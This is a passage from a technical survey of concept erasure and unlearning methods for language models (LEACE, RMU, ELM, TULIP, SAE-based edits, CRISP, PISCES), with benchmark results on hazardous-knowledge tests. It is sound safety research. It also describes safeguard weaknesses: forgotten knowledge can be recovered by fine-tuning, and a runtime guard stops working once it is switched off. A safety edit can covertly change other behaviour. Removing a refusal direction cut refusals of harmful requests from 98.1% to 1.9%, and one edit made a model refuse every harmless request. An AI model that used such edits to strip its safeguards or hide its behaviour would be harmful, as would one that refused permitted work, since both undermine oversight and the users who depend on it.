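The random deletions did almost nothing, so the damage came from the directions that LEACE removed. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. An older method that uses orthogonal projections did even more damage, raising LLaMA 7B to 3.24. They attribute the extra damage to the loss of other useful information.

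LEACE may have caused some of the same unwanted damage. After the edit, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. A model that had lost only information about parts of speech should still be able to predict as well as the table, so part of the drop in performance probably comes from putting the network into a state that never occurred in training.

Grammar is also unusually hard to erase without harm, since almost every sentence depends on it. Erasing a narrower concept, such as Harry Potter, might do far less harm. Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower concepts that test whether the model's behaviour changes as intended.

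As in work on locating concepts, an experiment on BERT showed that a concept can be easiest to read in one part of the network and matter most to accuracy in another. Earlier research had found that linear probes read parts of speech best from the early layers. But when Belrose and colleagues erased this information from one layer at a time, BERT's accuracy fell most at layer 11, near the end of the network.

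### What nonlinear predictors can still read

Two classes can have the same mean and still be distinguishable. Suppose that a component of the activation is 0 for every text without the concept, and +1 or −1 equally often for texts with it. Both classes have a mean of 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from this component. But its square is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, so squaring it recovers the label perfectly.

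Even a linear rule can partly detect the concept here. If the two classes are equally common, the rule "answer yes when the component is above 0.5" is right for half the texts with the concept and all those without it, or 75% overall. The theorem still holds because it concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Training with a convex loss would never produce this rule. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than "no linear classifier can detect the concept".

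The 85.0% that a small network recovered after INLP shows that real activations contain such nonlinear traces. To remove them, an editor has to match the classes' whole distributions, not only their means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, attempt this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the classes. With the kernel they use, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The editor chooses how many dimensions to keep. The best version usually applies a form of LEACE first, because matching distributions approximately can leave a difference in means.

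On GloVe, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of a nonlinear probe for gender from 100% to 51.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. Gender was harder to remove from BERT's representations of biographies without losing other information. Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%, where chance is 53.5%, but accuracy on professions also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping 50 dimensions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%.

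LEOPARD was less successful on tweets labelled by whether they used African-American or Standard American English. Probes still identified the dialect 57.2% of the time, against 50% by chance. Two older methods that rewrite activations with neural networks were better both at erasing the dialect and at keeping the activations useful. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that because a projection is linear, it has to delete many dimensions to remove a concept encoded nonlinearly.

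In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) instead train a series of small networks to rewrite the activations in stages. Their method, Obliviator, minimises a measure of dependence that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when the activation and the label are statistically independent. If they were fully independent, no predictor could recover the label from the activation. In practice, the measure is estimated from a finite sample and training only brings it close to zero, so the evidence for Obliviator is that the probes tested in the paper failed to recover the label.

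Akbari and colleagues used several nonlinear probes and reported the score of the most accurate one. On BERT, Obliviator lowered that score to about chance on all three of their datasets, while the best earlier method they tested left it 8 to 14 percentage points higher. They did not test LEOPARD.

The strength of the probe seems to matter. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that after applying KRaM, one of those earlier methods, a probe could still predict gender from the BERT biographies with accuracy about 3 points above chance. In the closest experiment by Akbari and colleagues, accuracy was at least 8 points above chance after every earlier method, including KRaM. The two teams trained the methods separately, so the difference in probes may not explain the whole gap.

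Complete erasure can also unavoidably remove other useful information. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, no activation that is independent of gender can predict profession perfectly, because a perfect prediction would reveal something about gender. The loss may still be small. On DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model than BERT, Obliviator only slightly reduced the accuracy of profession predictions when it was given profession labels.

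Belrose and colleagues conjecture that an editor cannot stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without destroying useful information, unless the editor knows in detail how the activations arise. In the worst case, a network could encode the concept like an encrypted message, which no practical probe would detect.

### Concepts that share a direction

LEACE changes activations as little as possible on average, but it does not protect any particular concept that the editor wants to keep. Let *u* be the direction of a concept to keep and *v* the direction of one to delete, each of length 1, and let *ρ* be the cosine of the angle between them. The editor would like a matrix *P* such that *Pu* = *u* and *Pv* = 0. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, proved that any such matrix must lengthen some activation by a factor of at least

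1/√(1 − *ρ*²)

The proof is short. Split *u* into a part along *v* and a part along a direction *t* at right angles to *v*:

*u* = *ρv* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *t*

Applying *P* to both sides leaves *u* unchanged on the left and removes the term in *v*, so *Pt* = *u*/√(1 − *ρ*²). An activation of length 1 along *t* therefore comes out with length 1/√(1 − *ρ*²). If *ρ* is 1 or −1, the two concepts lie on the same line, and no matrix can keep one while deleting the other.

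In the earlier example, where Harry Potter and Prince Harry had a cosine of 0.3, the factor is only 1.05. It rises to 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and to 7.1 at 0.99. The amplified output also points along *u*. At a cosine of 0.99, a third concept lying along *t* would register as Prince Harry at 7.1 times its original strength, so the edit could activate the Prince Harry concept on unrelated texts.

An editor can limit the amplification only by accepting a less exact result. Suppose an edit deletes *v* completely but at most doubles the length of any activation. If the cosine between *u* and *v* is 0.99, Samanta and colleagues' bound implies an error in *u* of at least 72% of its length.

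Belrose and colleagues found that scrubbing with LEACE at certain layers of some models amplified the activations until the computation failed. They solved this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens an activation. The theorem still applies to the blend because both edits make the class means equal, so any mixture of them does too.

Samanta and colleagues stress that their bound does not contradict the theorem behind LEACE, which does not guarantee that every other concept is preserved. They tested the extreme case, where two features, A and B, are placed in opposite directions, on 30 small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Before the edit, the networks' output for B distinguished inputs with B from those without it with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Erasing B with LEACE reduced the score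 to 0.502 but also more than doubled the mean squared error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0440.

Such networks sometimes place features in opposite directions on their own. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 of them and varied how often A and B could appear in the same input. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of the 240 networks where they appeared independently, and in 116 of the 240 where they never appeared together. Keeping them apart also made each feature slightly rarer, which may account for some of the increase. No one knows how often concepts in large language models share a line in this way, but pairs that seldom occur in the same text may be the most likely to do so.

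### One label, one layer and one set of inputs

Even where the guarantee holds exactly, it applies to one label at a time. Suppose an editor uses LEACE to remove the distinction between passages from Harry Potter and passages from other fantasy novels. Logistic regression can no longer separate the two groups. But a linear probe may still distinguish among the Potter passages, for example by whether a scene takes place at Hogwarts or at Harry's uncle's house. Removing each such distinction would require its own label and edit.

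The guarantee also holds only on average over the inputs used to compute the means. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across a whole set of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. For example, suppose one component averages +1 for female nurses and −1 for male nurses, with the signs reversed for surgeons. If the four groups are the same size, women and men have the same overall mean, but the component still predicts gender among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues reduced this problem by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

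A change of language or subject could have a similar effect, since means that are equal on English passages may differ on Russian ones. An unrepresentative sample also makes the edit worse. When Akbari and colleagues skewed their tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, erasing the dialect removed more of the information about sentiment.

Later layers can turn a nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one. In the example where a component is 0 without the concept and +1 or −1 with it, an MLP layer can compute the component's absolute value by adding two simple nonlinear units, one for positive inputs and one for negative. That value equals the label, so a linear probe can read it from the next layer. Attention can also bring the concept in from other positions in the text where the editor has not erased it. Scrubbing every layer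 addresses both problems, but only for linear predictors and the labels used to fit the edits.

LEACE replaces an activation *x* with *Px* + *b* and leaves the weights unchanged. An editor can make the edit permanent by replacing the next weight matrix *W* with *WP* and adding the constant *Wb*, since *W*(*Px* + *b*) = (*WP*)*x* + *Wb*. (Researchers have also used closed-form algebra to rewrite the weights of image generators directly.) But even the permanent version of LEACE is equivalent to changing only what reaches *W*, and the MLP layers could still link Harry Potter to Hogwarts. The theorem concerns only the covariance between activations and a label, so it doesn't limit how much information about Harry Potter the weights contain or how quickly further training could make the model use it again.

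## Experiments that retrain a model to scramble or redirect a concept

Researchers can decide what a model should compute on the forget set and train its weights until it does, instead of calculating an edit from a formula. The best-known method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with the WMDP benchmark. RMU scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text while holding its activations on other text in place.

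### How RMU works

RMU uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training changes. At a chosen layer ℓ, let *h* be the trained copy's activation at some token and *h*₀ the frozen copy's activation at the same token. Training minimises

*L* = *L*(forget) + α *L*(retain)

where *L*(forget) is the average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² over tokens in the forget set, and *L*(retain) is the average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over tokens in the retain set. The vector *u* is a random direction of length 1 that stays the same throughout training, and *c* sets the length of the target.

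If the forget loss fell to zero, every token of every forget text would have the same activation at layer ℓ. In a model edited this way to forget Harry Potter, later layers would receive the same activations for a question about Hogwarts as for one about Harry's owl.

Training changes only the MLP weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves memory. To remove two subjects, they alternated between them, with one update on biology and the next on computer security. They chose the settings separately for each model by trial:

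| Model | Layer ℓ | Target length *c* | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |

Because α is so large, training can satisfy both losses only if the edited layers respond differently to hazardous text and ordinary text. In effect, they have to learn to detect the forgotten subject. Suppose a token had exactly the same activation in a forget text and a retain text, and counted equally in both losses. The best compromise would be *h* = (*cu* + α*h*₀)/(1 + α). With α at 1,200, the activation would move only 1/1,201 of the way to the target.

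The target's length matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards the "novice" direction described above, but Li and colleagues found that its effect came from making the activations longer, and that a random direction worked just as well. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the long activations. Most current transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them, so a very long component along *u* shrinks everything else. If that component is 30 times as long as the rest of the activation, the rest is left with only about 3% of the standard length.

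The same value of *c* may be large at one layer and small at another. Adaptive RMU therefore sets *c* according to the length of the model's activation on each forget text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses Adaptive RMU as a baseline.

Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected texts closer to the forget set, on general biology and programming, but RMU worked better without them. They explain that a retain set similar to the forget set can teach the model some of the forgotten knowledge again. The drawback of general text is that it doesn't train the model to keep its knowledge of elementary virology.

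### What RMU did to test scores

The table shows scores before and after RMU. The WMDP and MMLU scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly. MT-Bench is a test of conversation, which GPT-4 scores out of 10.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP security | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
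| MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

(Published scores for the unedited Zephyr-7B differ by a point or two, so small gaps between experiments mean little.)

None of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B came close to RMU. The best of them on biology, SCRUB, left a score of 43.8% and reduced MT-Bench to 1.43, so the model could barely hold a conversation. RMU's scores are near, but not quite at, the 25% expected by chance. On the 1,273 biology questions, blind guessing would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of cases. The edited models may have kept a little knowledge or picked up cues from the wording of the options.

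RMU also lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive to publish. The model's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. Its chemistry score, which the researchers did not try to lower, stayed at 45.8%.

The MMLU average changed little, but scores in some related subjects fell much more. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. College biology lost about five points and college computer science lost one. An edit meant to remove expert knowledge of dangerous viruses also removed introductory knowledge of viruses in general.

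Researchers still use RMU as a baseline. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that methods like RMU disturb activations regardless of which features they contain, and proposes a more selective version. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports lower WMDP scores than RMU's on two models, with slightly higher MMLU scores. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) push activations away from their original position instead of towards a random target. They choose the layers by causal tracing and discard most of any weight change that would affect the model's outputs on retained text. They report a 1.7% loss of general ability on WMDP. KUDA changes several things at once, so this result does not show that tracing found the best layers, and Hase and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt that it did.

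### ELM: training towards the answers of a novice

RMU doesn't specify what an edited model should write when a user asks about the forgotten subject, and the result is often gibberish. Gandikota and colleagues therefore designed a method that does specify the output. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) trains a model to write text that the model itself would classify as written by someone who doesn't know the subject.

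ELM uses a language model's own ability to classify text. If a document begins "This text is written by a specialist in bioweapons", the model assigns a higher probability to technical text on that subject. By Bayes' rule, the more a description raises the probability of a text, the better the description fits that text according to the model, so ELM doesn't need a separate classifier.

Let *P*(*x*) be the original model's probability that *x* is the next token, given the text so far. ELM's target is

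*P*\*(*x*) ∝ *P*(*x*) × [*P*(*x* | novice) / *P*(*x* | expert)]^η

where "novice" and "expert" stand for descriptions placed before the text, η sets the strength of the edit, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the text is "Harry Potter studies" and the only possible next tokens are "magic" and "law". Without a description, the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the expert description, and 0.3 and 0.7 with the novice description. If η is 1, "magic" gets 0.6 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.2 and "law" gets 0.4 × 0.7/0.1 = 2.8. After scaling these values to sum to 1, the target probabilities are about 0.07 for "magic" and 0.93 for "law".

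Training then makes the edited model match this target on the forget set and the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Small models still tended to write incoherently about the erased subject, so Gandikota and colleagues added a third loss that trains these models on continuations sampled from the target distribution.

ELM leaves each original matrix *W* in place and trains an addition to it:

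*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

The matrix *B* has only a few columns and *A* has the same small number of rows, so the addition has low rank. (ROME's change to a matrix is the extreme case, with one column and one row.) Gandikota and colleagues found that such additions were most precise in early layers and damaged unrelated knowledge less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

They judged the results by four standards. The first three are the requirements described earlier, which they call innocence (no trace of the concept), specificity (other abilities intact) and seamlessness (fluent writing). The fourth is robustness to prompts designed to extract the erased knowledge. The table below covers the first three. To measure seamlessness, they used a different language model to compute the perplexity of the edited model's text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the text was as hard to predict as a random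 choice among 10 tokens.

| Model | Edit | WMDP biology | WMDP security | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
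| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU are about equal in innocence, RMU is slightly better in specificity, and ELM's text is more fluent. On the Llama models, ELM is much better at lowering WMDP scores and preserving MMLU scores, but RMU's text has lower perplexity. Lower perplexity does not necessarily mean better text, because repetitive text is easy to predict. After either edit, Llama 3 8B's text even has lower perplexity than the original model's.

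RMU's poor results on the Llama models may also be partly due to its settings, which need adjusting for each model. In a 2026 experiment described below, a method closely related to RMU reduced the average WMDP score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 58.7% to 34.0% and its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 62.7%. ELM's average WMDP score on that model was 29.7%, so its lead in innocence looks much smaller when the competing method is well tuned.

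ELM also worked on larger models. It reduced the biology score of Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7% to 33.1% and its MMLU score from 80.8% to 78.4%. At this size, training no longer needed the fluency loss. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at telling an expert's text from a novice's.

### TULIP: a different layer for each answer

RMU intervenes at one layer for the whole forget set. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single layer is enough. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors, and a retain-only copy on all but 10 of them. Then they ran the retain-only copy on questions about those 10 authors. At a chosen layer, they replaced its activation at the last position with the other copy's activation and let the remaining layers run.

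On its own, the retain-only copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly. The score was this high because the copy was given the question and the earlier words of each answer, and many of the remaining tokens were easy to guess. With a transplanted activation, it predicted 100% correctly. The copy was never trained on the facts, so they must have come from the activation.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a model produces an answer in two stages. Earlier layers build the answer into the activation (formation), and later layers turn it into a prediction (readout). An edit should disrupt only formation, since even a model that never learned the facts can carry out readout. This resembles the distinction Guo and colleagues drew between looking up a fact and extracting it.

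A transplant at the last layer would succeed almost automatically, because little remains except to convert the activation into token scores, so the score of 100% does not by itself establish where formation ends. The boundary between the stages is more informative. Kim and colleagues define it as the earliest layer at which a transplant succeeds and after which it succeeds at every layer. This boundary varied widely between tokens, so an edit at a single layer would come after the model had already formed some answers.

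Finding the boundary this way requires a retain-only model, which an editor normally doesn't have. TULIP (targeted unlearning at layers identified per-input) estimates it with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token scores as if it were the final one:

1. For each token of a forgotten answer, apply the logit lens at every layer.
2. Find the earliest layer from which the correct token has the highest score and keeps it through to the end.
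3. At that layer, train the model to reduce the squared cosine between the activation and the vector used to compute the correct token's score.
4. Meanwhile, keep the activations on the retain set close to the original model's at every layer.

If the third step succeeds fully, the activation is at right angles to the token's vector. The aim is the same as in directional ablation, but training builds the change into the weights, and the direction and layer both depend on the answer. The forget loss changes only the layers up to the estimated boundary. The retain loss is still needed because a layer that forms one answer may read out another.

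For TOFU, Kim and colleagues report the *p*-value of a test that compares the edited model with a retain-only model, averaged over three runs on Llama-3.1-8B. A higher value means less evidence that the two models differ. LUNAR redirects activations towards those that produce refusals, and NPO trains directly on the output to make the forgotten answers less likely.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
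|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

TULIP also preserved other answers at least as well as competing methods did. Scores fall from left to right partly because the test is more sensitive with the 400 questions about 20 authors than with the 40 about two. This makes TULIP's 0.72 more impressive, though a high *p*-value doesn't prove that two models are the same. TULIP's lead was less consistent on smaller models. For 20 authors on Llama-3.2-3B, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR scored 0.37.

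PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts, and the task is to forget one contract between two companies while keeping the others. On Llama 2 7B, TULIP scored 0.80 on the same kind of test, and the next best method scored 0.25. On Qwen3-4B, TULIP tied at 0.75 with GradDiff, which also trains on the output, but TULIP preserved the other answers better. Kim and colleagues report that TULIP also outperformed the other methods on WMDP, where the forget set is raw documents instead of questions and answers. They attribute the gains mainly to the choice of layer, because choosing a layer for each input improved existing methods too.

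WMDP is the hardest of the three tests, because it alone concerns pretrained knowledge.

### Redirecting a concept changes other behaviour

If RMU works with a random direction, it might also work with one that represents a concept. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained probes to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness, refusal and positive sentiment. They then trained models on the WMDP forget sets to move each activation from *h*₀ to *h*₀ + *cv*, where *v* is the concept's direction and *c* scales it. They also trained the models to keep activations on Wikipedia text the same. They used a random direction as a control.

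The table shows the effect on tasks unrelated to biology or computer security. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the average WMDP score after training with the concept direction.

| Direction and behaviour | Model | Before | Random direction | Concept direction | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: correct answers on TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 25.0 |
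| Refusal: harmless requests refused | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 31.8 |
| Positive sentiment: negative texts labelled positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 | 26.5 |
| Country to capital: capitals given without instructions | Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 27.4 |

WMDP scores started between 54% and 59%, so all of these edits also suppressed the hazardous knowledge. Someone who controlled the direction could therefore use an apparently ordinary safety edit to change a model's behaviour in other ways. Removing a direction can also be dangerous. When Huu-Tien and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove the refusal direction from its activations on the forget set, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%.

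These results also bear on how RMU works. The models had learned to shift their activations on hazardous text, yet they behaved differently on harmless requests. The most likely explanation is that the shift spreads to any text that the retain set does not protect, and an encyclopaedia contains few requests to an assistant. With a random direction, the same spread would usually go unnoticed, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is almost at right angles to any given concept. (Huu-Tien and colleagues prove this for directions drawn evenly from all possibilities. RMU's original recipe uses only positive numbers, which places *u* about 30 degrees from the direction whose entries are all equal, so the proof does not cover it exactly.)

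However, a random direction can sometimes cause damage. After one such edit, Mistral-7B gave an invalid answer for 93.2% of positive texts in the sentiment test. Damage of this kind may barely change a model's MMLU score. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused every harmless request in the test, but its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

Two further experiments show why training and a fixed direction are both necessary. When Huu-Tien and colleagues added concept directions while the model was running, without changing its weights, truthfulness changed but WMDP scores did not fall separately from MMLU scores, so the selectivity seems to come from training. When they trained with a new random direction at every step, Zephyr-7B's WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas training with a fixed direction lowered it to 26.5%. Random directions average out to zero, so when the target keeps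 changing, the best response is to leave the activation where it was.

These results suggest that misdirection interferes with the model's use of its knowledge rather than finding and deleting it. A refusal or sentiment direction doesn't identify facts about viruses, but pushing activations along either one makes those facts unavailable. Huu-Tien and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may be "superficial masking".

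### What a low score leaves open

Lowering a model's WMDP scores with little loss of other abilities is useful in itself to a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because users see only the output. But the knowledge may still be in the weights, since none of these methods directly trains the model to remove it.

A model could satisfy both of RMU's losses by changing very little. A single unit in the MLP layer at ℓ could respond only to hazardous text and add a very long vector along *u*. Activations on the forget set would then be close to the target, activations on the retain set would not change, and the other weights could still hold every fact about viruses. Removing that unit would restore the original model. Real training may find a less tidy solution, but the losses allow this one.

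ELM has a similar gap. Its training target combines the original model's predictions under different descriptions, but a model can imitate a novice without forgetting what an expert knows. TULIP removes the part of an activation that points directly to the answer, but the results on nonlinear erasure show that other parts can carry the same information in a different form.

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of models edited with RMU, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on WMDP questions. They took this as evidence that the edit did not merely hide the knowledge, although scrambled activations would make a probe fail whether or not the knowledge remained. They also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. An analysis of the edited Zephyr-7B on the forum LessWrong concluded, in its title,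 that *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an edited Mistral-7B on the computer-security forget set, its score on the security questions recovered.

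## Experiments that cut identified features out of a model

RMU and related methods change the whole activation on hazardous text. Someone who knew which features represent the concept could change only those features. Researchers have tried this on the activations while the model runs, on the MLP weights and on the token embeddings.

### Setting features to negative values

A sparse autoencoder supplies the candidate features. Its encoder computes the strength of each feature in an activation *h*, and its decoder rebuilds *h* approximately from those strengths. If a feature with direction *v* has strength *f*, an editor can set the strength to −*c* by changing the activation to

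*h*′ = *h* − (*f* + *c*)*v*

For a feature of strength 4 and *c* = 20, this subtracts 24*v*. Setting the feature to zero would subtract only 4*v*.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried setting features to zero and to negative values in two small chat models from Google's Gemma family, using the biology part of WMDP. Zero had little effect, but negative values worked. This is probably because the dictionary only approximates the activation, so some of the concept remains in other features and in the part the dictionary misses, and a negative value can counteract what remains.

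Farrell and colleagues found that changing a single biology feature made a model fail some WMDP questions, with few side effects outside biology. To cover several topics, they had to change many features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as RMU's. They concluded that either the dictionaries or the intervention method would have to improve before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

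### Intervening only on relevant texts

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, blame the side effects on the way of intervening. The earlier method changed a feature at any token where it was active, whatever the rest of the text was about. A virus feature might be active at one word of a history question about the influenza of 1918, and changing it there could spoil the answer. Their own method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), examines the whole text first:

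1. Compute each feature's mean squared activation on the forget set and on the retain set. Keep the features with the highest ratios between the two, and from these select the 10 to 20 that are strongest on the forget set.
2. For any text, compute the share of tokens at which at least one selected feature is active.
3. Choose a threshold that about 95% of retain texts fall below.
4. If a text exceeds the threshold, set all the selected features to −*c* at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

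Suppose the threshold is 10%. A software manual that mentions an installation "wizard" might activate a Harry Potter feature at 2 of its 200 tokens, or 1%, so DSG would not intervene. A page of the novels might activate the feature at 60 of 200 tokens, or 30%, so DSG would intervene.

Muhamed and colleagues give some theoretical support for using squared activations. They show that, under simplifying assumptions, a feature's mean squared activation is proportional to how much the model's output would change if the feature were set to zero.

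They tested DSG on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only the 522 WMDP biology questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, so the unedited model scored 100%. Each method also had to keep at least 99% of the score on a similar selection of MMLU questions. DSG reduced the biology score to 29.6%, RMU to 50.0% and the method of Farrell and colleagues to 59.2%. The strict limit on side effects probably explains part of RMU's high score, since RMU has come close to 25% on a version of the same model when larger side effects were allowed.

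DSG also performed well on a Harry Potter task, which was to forget the novels while retaining a fan encyclopaedia about them. After fine-tuning on both, the model scored 33.9 on questions about the novels and 35.3 on the retained content. DSG lowered the first score to 1.8 and raised the second to 37.1. The edited model still contained a good deal of information about Harry Potter, so the result mainly shows that DSG can separate two sources on one subject, rather than remove the concept.

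DSG does not change the weights, so it suits a company that lets customers use a model but keeps control of the software, the case Muhamed and colleagues had in mind. When they fine-tuned the model on the WMDP biology questions themselves, with DSG active during and after training, its score stayed near chance for about seven passes over the data. An attacker who could switch DSG off would not face this obstacle.

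### Training the weights to suppress features

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to build a lasting edit. It first selects the features that are active at many more tokens of the forget set than of the retain set. It then keeps only those with a high enough ratio of total activation on the forget set to total activation on the retain set. For example, a feature whose activations add up to 2,700 on texts about dangerous viruses and 90 on general biology has a ratio of 30.

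Training changes the weights through a low-rank addition, as in ELM, and balances three losses:

- On the forget set, it reduces the activation of the selected features, together with a weighted term for the average activation of all features.
- On the retain set, it keeps the model's activations close to the original ones.
- On 20 harmless sentences about the subject, it keeps the final layer's activations close to the original ones, so that the model still writes fluently.

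The table gives results for biology. "Ordinary biology" means school and college questions from MMLU. A language model scored fluency from 0 to 2.

| Model | Edit | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
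| Gemma 2 2B | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP's main advantage is that it preserves a model's knowledge of ordinary biology, which RMU and ELM damage. When Ashuach and colleagues prompted the edited Llama models with "Viral replication requires host cells", RMU's version produced a jumble of short words and ELM's wrote "blah blah blah". CRISP's version wrote a readable account of how a virus uses viral proteins to manipulate the host cell. The methods differed less on computer security.

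The first loss measures only what the autoencoder can detect. A model could reduce this loss by moving the information to a direction the encoder does not respond to. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge may persist in distributed form and leave resistance to extraction for future work.

### PISCES: removing features from the MLP weights

PISCES (precise in-parameter suppression for concept erasure) changes the weights directly, without further training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use the fact that an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns of *W*₂, so an autoencoder trained on such outputs can also decompose the columns themselves. For Harry Potter, the method works like this:

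1. Convert each feature in the autoencoder's dictionary into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Select the features whose highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens are mostly words such as "Hogwarts", and check the selection by hand.
2. Run the encoder on every column of *W*₂ to measure how strongly the column contains each selected feature. Call the largest strength found for a feature *M*.
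3. Choose the columns in which the strength is at least τ*M*, where τ is a fraction set by the editor.
4. In those columns, set the feature's strength to −μ*M*, where μ controls the force of the edit.
5. Use the decoder to turn the altered strengths back into a column, and put it in place of the old one.

For example, if *M* is 10, τ is 0.5 and μ is 4, PISCES edits every column in which the feature has a strength of at least 5, and sets the strength there to −40. When a prompt activates one of these columns, the layer pushes the model away from Harry Potter. The threshold limits side effects, because the decoder reproduces each column slightly inaccurately and the errors would accumulate if PISCES rewrote every column.

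Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, guns and uranium. They asked the model 50 questions about each concept, without answer options, and had another language model mark the replies. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on texts about the concept after deleting any passage that contained an answer. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's. MEMIT is related to ROME and edits many facts at once.

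| Model | Edit | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
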